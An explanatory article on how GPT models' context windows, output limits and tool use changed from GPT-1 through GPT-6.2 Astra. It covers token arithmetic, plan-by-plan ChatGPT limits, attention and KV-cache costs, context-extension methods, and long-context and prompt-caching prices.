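# Context windows and tool use in successive GPT models, and what their growth says about the next release

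## What do "context window", "file attachment" and "tool use" refer to?

GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) is a series of language models that the American company OpenAI has released since 2018. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Most people know the models through ChatGPT, the chat service that OpenAI launched in late 2022.

GPT-1 could take in 512 tokens, a little over a page. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can handle about a million. The early models could only return text, while the current ones can also search the web, run code, work through a user's files and operate a computer. Three terms describe most of this growth. The context window is the most text a model can handle in one request. A file attachment is a document that a user sends with a request, and its contents have to enter the context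 window before the model can work on them. Tool use means that the model has the software around it do something, such as run a search, and then continues with the result.

### Tokens and pages

Models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. A word's first token usually includes the space before the word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the string "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Rare words take more tokens than common ones. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four.

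For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. IBM's *What is a context window?* uses 1.5 tokens per word, which gives a token count about an eighth higher for the same text. Neither figure applies to other languages. IBM cites a sentence that needed more than seven times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, although the Telugu version had fewer characters.

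Pages are a looser unit still, but OpenAI's own estimates imply a size for them. According to ai-toolbox.co's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), which copies OpenAI's plan table of September 2026, the two larger ChatGPT windows take about 320 and 680 pages of input. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* puts the input share of windows of those sizes at 128,000 and 272,000 tokens. Both pairs work out at 400 tokens, or 300 words, to the page. A 30-page contract then converts like this:

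30 pages × 300 words = 9,000 words
9,000 words ÷ 0.75 words per token = 12,000 tokens

At 500 words per page, which is common in contracts, the same 30 pages come to 20,000 tokens. Any page count for a context window therefore depends heavily on the assumed number of words per page.

### The context window as a budget

OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, and counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward it. Reasoning tokens are the working that a model writes before its visible answer. Users do not see them as part of the answer, but OpenAI counts them as output and bills them as such. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these limits:

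922,000 input tokens + 128,000 output tokens = 1,050,000 tokens

At 400 tokens per page, the input share is about 2,300 pages. The output limit stays at 128,000 tokens even when the input is short, and reasoning counts toward that limit. If the model uses 50,000 tokens for reasoning, at most 78,000 remain for the answer.

The user's words are often a small part of the input. The software also sends a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), a description of every available tool, and any stored facts about the user. For example, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a total window of 27,000 tokens for quick answers on the free plan, but room for only about 12 pages of user input. Those pages take up about 4,800 tokens, less than a fifth of the total. *The Context Window Gap* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, puts the system prompt at about 5,000 tokens and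 the tool descriptions at 2,000 to more than 100,000, depending on how many outside services the user has connected.

Earlier messages in a conversation also take up room in the context window. The model handles each request independently, so a chat feels continuous only because the software resends the earlier messages with every new request. OpenAI can store the conversation and resend it for the developer, but it still bills the earlier tokens as input each time. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to cut or summarize part of it.

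IBM compares the context window to working memory. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up no room in the window.

### One request with a file and a tool

Suppose a purchasing manager attaches a 30-page supply contract to a message. She asks for a summary and wants to know whether the copper price in the contract is still close to the market price.

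First, software extracts the file's text and places it in the context window, where it takes up about 12,000 tokens, just as it would if she had typed it. If the contract were too long for the window, the software could search it and pass on only the best-matching passages, a method called retrieval.

The model needs a tool to find today's copper price, because GPT-6 Astra's training data end on April 30, 2026, and the contract holds only the old price, so today's figure is in neither the weights nor the window. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case a web search for the current price. Other software goes online to run the search and adds the result to the window, and the model uses it to finish its answer. For tools that developers supply themselves, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states, "Your application still executes the tool".

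The whole job might use 12,000 tokens for the contract and, with plausible figures for the other parts, 5,000 for instructions and tool descriptions, 2,000 for search results, 3,000 for reasoning and 600 for the answer. The total, 22,600 tokens, is about 2% of GPT-6 Astra's window. On the free plan, the contract alone is more than twice as long as the 12 pages that OpenAI estimates will fit.

A larger context window doesn't help with the price check if the search tool is missing, and neither does longer reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* tells users who get incomplete results to check that the model has the files, connected apps and permissions it needs, because more reasoning effort "cannot supply missing information or access".

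### Model, API, chat product and harness

A "release" from OpenAI can change any of four things, and they often change at different times.

The trained model is the set of weights. A new model can be better at reasoning, writing code or using long inputs even if no published limit changes. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same 1,050,000-token window and 128,000-token output limit for GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6, from the capable Sol to the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna.

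The API (application programming interface) is how other programs send requests to a model. It determines which features outside developers can use, and within what limits. Some features are released together with a model, such as GPT-6's option to keep reasoning while a tool is still running.

The chat product is ChatGPT itself, with its plans, menus, file uploads and usage limits.

A harness is the software around a model that runs its tool calls and decides what stays in its context window. ChatGPT and Codex have different harnesses, and outside companies write their own. On September 10, 2026, OpenAI began offering the Codex harness to developers as a service that manages long sessions and shortens their history when it grows too large. This was a change to the API and involved no new model.

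Models sold under one name can have very different context windows. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) announced a window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and one million in the API. ChatGPT had several others, depending on the plan and on whether the user chose Thinking, which reasons at length, or the faster Instant.

| Where GPT-5.5 runs | Total window (tokens) | Division |
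|---|---:|---|
| API | 1,050,000 | output up to 128,000 |
| Codex | 400,000 | 272,000 input, 128,000 output |
| ChatGPT Thinking, Pro plan | 400,000 | 272,000 input, 128,000 output |
| ChatGPT Thinking, other paid plans | 256,000 | 128,000 input, 128,000 output |
| ChatGPT Instant, Pro and Enterprise | 128,000 | not published |
| ChatGPT Instant, Plus and Business | 32,000 | not published |
| ChatGPT Instant, Free | 16,000 | not published |

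Even these figures are uncertain. OpenAI's help page lists a limit of 16,000 tokens for free users of GPT-5.5 Instant, while its pricing page lists 27,000. The limit may have risen without a change of model name, or one of the pages may be wrong.

A harness can also shrink the window of a model that is already in use. In July 2026, the input budget for GPT-5.6 in Codex fell from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, while the API stayed at 1,050,000. Users noticed on July 13, when long sessions began running out of space sooner, and a Codex update on July 18 changed the program's built-in settings to match. The lower figure is the input limit OpenAI had given for the older GPT-5. *The Context Window Gap* defends the cap on grounds of cost and accuracy, but *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* (2026) notes that the published code change does not reveal OpenAI's reasons.

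The gap persists in the newest generation. Pi, a program that connects to models from several providers, lists GPT-6.2 Astra with a context window of 1.05 million tokens on Microsoft's Azure cloud and 272,000 in Codex. GPT-6.2 Sol has a larger Codex window, at 500,000 tokens, although Astra is OpenAI's more capable line, so ranking the two by Codex window would put the less capable model first.

### Changes between versions

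Growth "between versions" therefore includes both the step from one model to the next and changes to the product while the model stays the same. Product changes are frequent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* record that from August 13, 2026, users could open Google Drive files in a chat without uploading them. On August 25, Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs, became able to complete tasks on websites that require a login. Files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint followed on September 10. None of these changes required a new model, but GPT-6 Astra was released during the same period, on September 3. Someone who tried the same office task in early August and again in mid-September could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the file connections.

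Product names and differences in availability make the comparison harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's menu means GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest one. Users who had left the menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 without choosing it. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, found that Plus subscribers had GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex but not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API.

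### Advertised window and effective length

All the window sizes so far are limits on how much input a model or product will accept. The advertised window is the context window that the developer states for a model, and anyone can check it by sending a long enough request. Finding out how well the model uses the input it accepts takes an experiment. Effective length is the input length up to which a model still does a given task at a given accuracy.

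A model has no single effective context length, because how much text it can handle depends on the task. It might find a single name in 800,000 tokens of text and still fail to reconcile twenty contract clauses spread over 200,000. Performance can also depend on where the relevant passage is. IBM cites research from 2023 in which models did best when that passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle.

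Writers do not always distinguish between these terms. *The Context Window Gap* uses "effective" both for what a model can reason over without losing precision and for the 258,400 input tokens that remain in Codex after a 5% safety margin. Software sets the second limit, and a model can do a task badly even when the input is far below it.

People who plan around coming models have good reason to watch the published numbers, which are precise and often appear early, but the numbers can mislead. In June 2026 *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* (2026) advised developers to review their settings in case GPT-5.6 came with a window of 1.5 million tokens. GPT-5.6 came with 1,050,000, the same as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line, rose from 75.1% for GPT-5.4 to 82.7% for GPT-5.5, even though the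 API window did not change. However, even a very good model could not have found the copper price without a search tool. Can a forecaster infer near-term capability from these product specifications?

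## How long has the context window been in each GPT release?

OpenAI's longest context window is now about 2,050 times as long as its first. Almost all of that growth came by April 2025, when GPT-4.1 reached a million tokens. OpenAI has replaced its best model several times since then, but the limit has changed by less than 1%.

The table gives the context window, in tokens, that OpenAI advertised to developers for each release. It includes o1 and o3, the reasoning models that OpenAI sold under separate names before GPT-5 took over their role.

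| Release | Date | Context window | Maximum output |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 512 | shared |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1,024 | shared |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2,048 | shared |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 4,096 | shared |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 or 32,768 | shared |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 4,096 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128,000 | 4,096, later 16,384 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
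| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 128,000 | 16,384 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,047,576 | 32,768 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 400,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
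| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |

"Shared" means that OpenAI set no separate limit on output, so the prompt and the answer only had to fit in the window together.

The first three figures appear in OpenAI's research papers on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Training fixed the window in those models. GPT-1, for example, learned one set of numbers for each of 512 positions in the text, so it had none for a 513th token. OpenAI has published little about the design of GPT-4 and its successors, so outsiders know their windows only as limits on what the service accepts.

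In September 2026, ai-toolbox.co copied the exact limits for several of the later models from OpenAI's model pages. The coding versions released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had the same limits as GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex* and *GPT-5.2-Codex*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives that model's limits but no release date.

Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release of the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17. TrustList's software directory page, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the same limits as for GPT-6 Astra, including 922,000 tokens of input. A price comparison, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens through OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promotes better results with fewer output tokens.

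### How fast the window grew

A doubling time turns these steps into a rate. It is the number of months between two releases divided by the number of times the window doubled. From the larger version of GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, for example:

1,047,576 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 32, or five doublings
25 months ÷ 5 doublings = 5 months per doubling

The same calculation for OpenAI's longest window in each period gives very different rates:

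| Period | Window at start and end | Months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2018 to November 2022 | 512 to 4,096 | 54 | 18 |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | 4,096 to 32,768 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| March 2023 to April 2025 | 32,768 to 1,047,576 | 25 | 5 |
| April 2025 to November 2026 | 1,047,576 to 1,050,000 | 19 | no real growth |

The context window doubled every 18 months on average until 2022. It then grew eightfold in less than four months, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and has doubled every five months on average since March 2023.

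Both rates also depend on the start and end points chosen. ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series also included text-davinci-002, an API model from March 2022 with about the same window. Using the March date gives a doubling time of 15 months instead of 18. Counting a code-writing model in the series that accepted about 8,000 tokens shortens it to 11 months.

The five-month doubling time is measured from the 32,768-token GPT-4, which OpenAI at first offered to only a few customers. Measured from the ordinary GPT-4, with 8,192 tokens, it is 3.6 months. The end point matters even more. On April 1, 2025, OpenAI's longest window was still o1's 200,000 tokens, and the doubling time since the 32,768-token GPT-4 was more than nine months. The release of GPT-4.1 two weeks later reduced it to five.

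GPT-6.2 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is 2,424 tokens (about six pages) more than GPT-4.1. At the growth rate described above, its window would be about 15 million tokens.

Context windows have stopped growing before. GPT-3's 2,048 tokens remained the limit for OpenAI's general-purpose models for almost two years, and GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens remained OpenAI's longest window for 13 months. Longer windows followed both times, so 19 months without growth doesn't show that a million tokens is a permanent limit.

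The current plateau is much shorter if only reasoning models count. Their context window grew from 200,000 tokens in o1 to 400,000 in GPT-5 and 1,050,000 in GPT-5.4, doubling about every six months. On that count, growth stopped in March 2026, only eight months before GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4.1 did not reason before answering, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count it in the same series as later models.

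Output limits grew on a different schedule from context windows. They rose from 4,096 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo to 128,000 with GPT-5, a 31-fold increase in 21 months, and have not changed since August 2025.

### Newer models with shorter windows

The context window has shrunk from one release to the next more than once. GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1 with a window of 128,000 tokens, compared with o1's 200,000. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, with a window less than a fifth as long.

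GPT-5 was the most important case, because it became OpenAI's main model. Its window of 400,000 tokens was 62% shorter than GPT-4.1's, and the loss of input was greater still, since GPT-5 set aside much more of the window for output:

GPT-4.1: 1,047,576 − 32,768 = 1,014,808 tokens of input
GPT-5: 400,000 − 128,000 = 272,000 tokens of input

GPT-4.1 could take a 2,000-page legal case file, about 800,000 tokens, in one request, but GPT-5 could not. GPT-5 was still the more capable model for most work, so window size alone was a poor guide to choosing between them.

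The later million-token models still accept less input than GPT-4.1 did in April 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model, has a slightly larger total window, but it accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, about 9% less than GPT-4.1 could take with room left for its longest answer.

Context windows in cheaper models followed a similar path. GPT-4.1 mini and nano had the same million-token window as GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 mini and nano have 400,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 itself has 1,050,000. The long window returned in GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version, which ai-toolbox.co lists with 1,050,000 tokens at a fiftieth of GPT-6 Astra's input price.

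### The same model in the API, Codex and ChatGPT

All these figures are for the API. For people who use OpenAI's own products, a new model often brings no change at all.

GPT-5.4's context window differed between products. In the API, it was more than two and a half times as long as GPT-5.2's. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking had the same windows as GPT-5.2 Thinking. Codex had a standard window of 272,000 tokens, with a million available as an experiment. Developers had to change two settings to try the longer window, and any request above 272,000 tokens counted double against their usage limits.

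Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a 400,000-token window for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The input share of that window was 272,000 tokens, the same as the figure given for GPT-5.4, so the window probably didn't grow. OpenAI seems to have quoted the input share for GPT-5.4 and the total for GPT-5.5, which would explain the apparent increase of almost half.

GPT-5.6 had a larger context window in Codex at first, but lost the increase in the cut of July 2026. Some paying users called the cut a "severe regression", according to *The Context Window Gap*. They could not avoid it by keeping an older version of Codex. *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* describes a report from a user whose older version had already received the lower limit from OpenAI's servers. Raising the limit in the settings doesn't help either, because the servers can still refuse a request that is too long.

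OpenAI also uses 272,000 input tokens as a price boundary in its API and charges more for requests above it. It has not said whether this boundary and the Codex limit have the same cause.

### ChatGPT's limits by plan

These are the limits for instant and reasoning models that ai-toolbox.co copied from OpenAI's plan tables on September 9, 2026:

| Plan | Instant window (tokens) | Instant input | Reasoning window (tokens) | Reasoning input |
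|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free | 27,000 | 12 pages | varies | varies |
| Go, Plus and Business | 54,000 | 40 pages | 256,000 | 320 pages |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 250 pages | 256,000 | 320 pages |
| Pro | 128,000 | 250 pages | 400,000 | 680 pages |

Go costs $8 a month and Plus costs $20, but they have the same windows. Only Pro, which starts at $100, has the 400,000-token window. That is less than 40% of the API's limit.

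The gap is widest on the free plan, where the default model is GPT-5.6 Luna. It accepts 1,050,000 tokens through the API, about 39 times the 27,000 it accepts in a free chat.

Overhead also takes up a larger share of small windows. At 400 tokens per page, the estimated input for instant answers is about 4,800 tokens on the free plan, 16,000 on Plus and 100,000 on Pro. That leaves 22,000 to 38,000 tokens on each plan for everything else. Because this overhead grows much more slowly than the window, Plus has twice the free plan's window but more than three times its room for input. OpenAI says the input figures are approximate and can change with the features in use and the content of a user's memory.

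OpenAI's pages give conflicting context windows for paid plans as well as for Free. A June 2026 copy of the GPT-5.5 help page lists an instant window of 32,000 tokens for Plus and Business, while the plan tables list 54,000. The plan tables' figure is about 1.7 times as high, the same ratio as for Free, so a single increase or a single outdated page could explain both differences. For GPT-5.5 Thinking on Enterprise, one help page lists 196,000 tokens, while the plan table lists 256,000.

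It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 changed any of this. By early December, OpenAI was rolling the model out in ordinary chats for instant and reasoning answers. OpenAI's help page lists the models and thinking levels on each plan but gives no window sizes.

### Other developers' windows

Google offered a million-token context window 14 months before OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. It announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 with a window of that size for a limited group of testers, and extended it to two million tokens for all developers that June.

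Anthropic also moved to long context windows early. It gave its Claude model a 100,000-token window in May 2023, when GPT-4 had at most 32,768 tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with 128,000 tokens that November, and Anthropic released Claude 2.1 with 200,000 about two weeks later. Claude did not get a million-token option until August 2025, a few days after OpenAI launched GPT-5 with 400,000.

Since then, the main commercial models have settled near the same size. By July 2026, Google, Anthropic and xAI all documented windows of a million tokens or more. Google and xAI had earlier offered larger windows. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, had half the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. xAI offered two million tokens with Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, but its later flagship, Grok 4.3, has one million. Because other companies' windows have levelled off too, OpenAI's plateau is less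 likely to have a cause specific to OpenAI.

Meta advertised a window of ten million tokens, or about 25,000 pages, for Llama 4 Scout, which it released in April 2025, nine days before GPT-4.1. People can still run Scout because Meta published its weights, so the longest window available in late 2026 is at least ten million tokens, more than nine times GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Scout's ten-million-token figure warrants more caution than the others. Meta trained the model on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to generalize to longer ones. The first companies to host Scout offered windows of a few hundred thousand tokens or less, so a customer who wanted all ten million would have had to find the hardware to run the model themselves.

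## What does a long context window cost, and how was the cost brought down?

When a prompt is longer, the model does more computing for each token it reads and keeps more data in fast memory while it writes the answer. Engineers have sharply reduced both the computing and the memory needed since 2021, but OpenAI still charges twice as much per input token for very long prompts.

OpenAI keeps the design of its recent commercial models private, so most of what outsiders know about the methods comes from open models, whose developers release the weights and describe the design. One of these is OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025.

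### Comparing every token with every earlier one

GPT models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is attention, which updates the model's representation of each token using the tokens before it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example "she sat by the river bank", where "river" shifts the meaning of "bank" from finance toward water.

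The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would help to interpret the token, the key represents what information the token can provide, and the value holds that information. The model multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then averages the values using those weights.

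The model compares each token in a prompt with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a prompt of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

Comparisons are only part of the work, however. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) separates them from a second part, which grows only in proportion to length because the model also multiplies each token's numbers by its weights. In short prompts the second part is much the larger. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, shows where the balance shifts. In a million-token prompt, the average token has 500,000 others before it:

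Weights: 2 operations × 405 billion weights ≈ 0.8 trillion operations per token
Attention: 4 operations × 126 layers × 16,384 numbers × 500,000 earlier tokens ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per token

In a prompt of a million tokens, each token takes about six times as much work as in a short prompt, compared with about 1.5 times in a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million therefore multiplies the total work by about 40, well short of the hundredfold increase expected if all the work grew with the square of the prompt's length.

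Probably no method can compute attention in less than quadratic time on every input. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that this holds even for approximate answers, unless a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems is false. Shortcuts can still work on ordinary text, because the proof concerns the hardest possible inputs.

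### The KV cache

To write each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Software keeps them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in each layer, and the head size is how many numbers each head's key contains. For GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with two bytes per number, the formula gives:

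GPT-3: 2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 ≈ 4.7 MB per token
4.7 MB × 2,048 tokens ≈ 9.7 GB

Llama 3.1 405B: 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 ≈ 0.52 MB per token
0.52 MB × 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 516 GB

The GPT-3 figure is an upper bound, because some of its layers used only nearby tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so 516 GB is what its design would need for a million tokens. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies used in 2024, has 80 GB of memory. One user's 516 GB cache would fill more than six H100s, not counting the model's weights.

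Published hardware requirements fit this arithmetic. The software developer Simon Willison reports in *20 posts tagged “long-context”* that Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M needs at least 120 GB of memory for a million tokens. The formula gives 57 GB for the cache, the weights take about 15 GB, and the rest is working space.

The cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read all of it for every token the model writes. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), developers have to fix a maximum window in advance because the stored keys and values, and the work of searching them, keep growing.

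### Methods for lengthening the window

Before cost became the main obstacle, models had trouble with positions they had never seen in training. Rotary encoding, which researchers in China introduced in 2021, replaced learned positions like GPT-1's with a rule. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score for a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, which is proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The rule can be applied to any position, but models still did badly at distances longer than those in their training text.

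In June 2023, researchers at Meta found a simple remedy, position interpolation. To stretch a 2,048-token window to 8,192, they divided every position by four, so token 8,000 got the angle token 2,000 used to have. A short round of further training let the model adapt, and the method extended the first Llama models' windows to 32,768 tokens. But dividing by four also puts neighboring tokens a quarter as far apart, which makes them harder to distinguish.

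YaRN, published later that year, leaves the fast-rotating pairs unchanged, since they distinguish nearby tokens, and compresses the slow ones, which track long distances. OpenAI used YaRN to give gpt-oss-120b a window of 131,072 tokens.

Storing the scores was another obstacle. A full table of scores for a million tokens would have a trillion entries and take up 2 TB for a single head in a single layer. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) showed that software can avoid storing the table by going through the keys a block at a time and keeping only running totals. This gives exactly the same result but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

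FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, applied this idea to the way graphics chips move data. A graphics chip has a small, very fast memory and a much larger, slower main memory. Ordinary attention spent much of its time moving scores between the two. FlashAttention finishes each block in the fast memory and writes only the result to main memory. It made training GPT-2 about three times as fast.

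Ring attention, introduced in 2023, splits one prompt across many chips. With eight chips and a million tokens, each chip holds 125,000 tokens. Each chip first compares its own queries with its own keys, then passes those keys and values to the next chip and receives another block from the chip before it. After eight rounds, the chips have compared every query with every key. They compute while the data travel, so the transfers add little time. Adding chips allows a longer prompt but doesn't reduce the total work.

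Other methods shrink the KV cache itself. GPT-3 stored separate keys and values for each of the 96 heads in a layer. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set. *Poolformer* (2025) notes that multi-query attention speeds models up by saving memory but leaves the number of comparisons quadratic. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each small group of heads shares a set. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads but eight sets of keys and values, so its cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if every head had its own set.

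The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024. It stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and the model reconstructs the keys and values for all its heads from that list. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI combined grouped-query attention with a 128-token attention limit in half the layers, so those layers' part of the cache stops growing once the context reaches that length.

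None of these four models accepts a million tokens, but the formula shows what each design would need:

| Model | Released | Cache per token | Cache at a million tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 4.7 MB | 4,700 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 0.52 MB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.07 MB | 70 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 0.04 MB | 37 GB |

Sparse attention also reduces the comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, uses a small calculation to give every earlier token a rough score, then runs full attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the text. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it released the experimental version. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the same method in GLM-5, released in February 2026. The rough scoring still covers every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length,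 but each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention. The cache doesn't shrink, because any token might be among the 2,048 highest-scoring for a later one.

A model must also be trained on long text, which is scarce. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens, so a million-token document would be as long as ten of those novels. Developers can join shorter documents together, but if the documents are unrelated, the earlier ones don't help the model predict the later ones, so developers also generate artificial tasks whose answers depend on distant passages. Meta used about 800 billion tokens, roughly 5% of the model's training text, to extend Llama 3.1 405B's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages.

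### Long-context prices

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Above 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. The table compares two requests with answers of the same length:

| | 250,000 input tokens | 900,000 input tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input | $2.50 | $18.00 |
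| Output (10,000 tokens) | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Total | $3.00 | $18.75 |

The longer request has 3.6 times as much input and costs 6.25 times as much. At the boundary, one more input token raises the price of a 272,000-token request from $3.22 to $6.19, with the same output. A developer who splits the 900,000 tokens into four requests, each with a 10,000-token answer, pays $11.00 in total, but the model then can't compare passages in different requests.

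The surcharge roughly matches the extra computing that a long prompt would need in an open model, though OpenAI's costs may be quite different. In Llama 3.1 405B, the average token in a 900,000-token prompt would take about 2.5 times as much computing as in a 250,000-token prompt. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 a million-token option in August 2025, it doubled the input price above 200,000 tokens. Willison records that Anthropic dropped the premium in March 2026 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while Google and OpenAI kept theirs.

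Filling the context window of OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, is still expensive despite better methods. In April 2025, GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens with no surcharge for length, so a 900,000-token prompt cost $1.80. The same prompt costs ten times as much with Astra, though Astra is far more capable, which may account for some of the increase. It costs 18 cents with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest version in OpenAI's October 2026 price table.

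Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. TrustList lists the same surcharge above 272,000 tokens, so the long request in the example would cost $15.00.

### Prompt caching

An agent may send nearly the same text to the model hundreds of times, since each request contains the whole session so far. Prompt caching keeps the KV cache from one request so that the next can use it. When a new request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model processes only what follows them. A change near the beginning, even a new timestamp, makes the cache unusable from that point on.

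*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this repetition coding agents produce, using about 357,000 model calls recorded from 43 developers who used Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for their own work. A typical Codex call reused about 116,000 tokens, added 886 and produced 184. With the stored keys and values, the model makes about 100 million comparisons to read the new tokens, while rereading the entire prompt would take 6.8 billion.

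OpenAI introduced prompt caching in October 2024 with a 50% discount on repeated input. The discount rose to 75% with GPT-4.1 and 90% with GPT-5, which OpenAI attributes to more efficient serving. It is 95% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens for at least 30 minutes. Ten requests that share the same long beginning cost this much, as a multiple of reading it once:

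No caching: 10 × 1 = 10
Most recent models: 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15
GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.25 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.70

At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the typical Codex call costs about 6 cents with caching and 94 cents without it. Anthropic's discount is larger. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens for new input, the same as Astra, but 20 cents for cached input, half of OpenAI's 40 cents.

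Even so, the cost of long sessions adds up. Zhu and colleagues estimated that rereading cached text made up 59.5% of the cost of the calls they recorded, compared with 11.2% for the model's output. With GPT-6.2 Astra, rereading costs $8 over 100 calls with 200,000 cached tokens each. At 900,000 cached tokens per call, it costs $72, partly because the surcharge also doubles the cached price. Cache misses add to the cost, and they happened mostly when a user took so long to reply that the provider had already deleted the stored data.

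Caching also shortens the wait for an answer. In an OpenAI test of 2,300 prompts, the first token arrived 7% sooner with caching for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts longer than 150,000 tokens.

### Cost, delay and demand

OpenAI has not explained why its longest window has stayed near a million tokens since April 2025. High cost, long delays and weak demand are plausible reasons.

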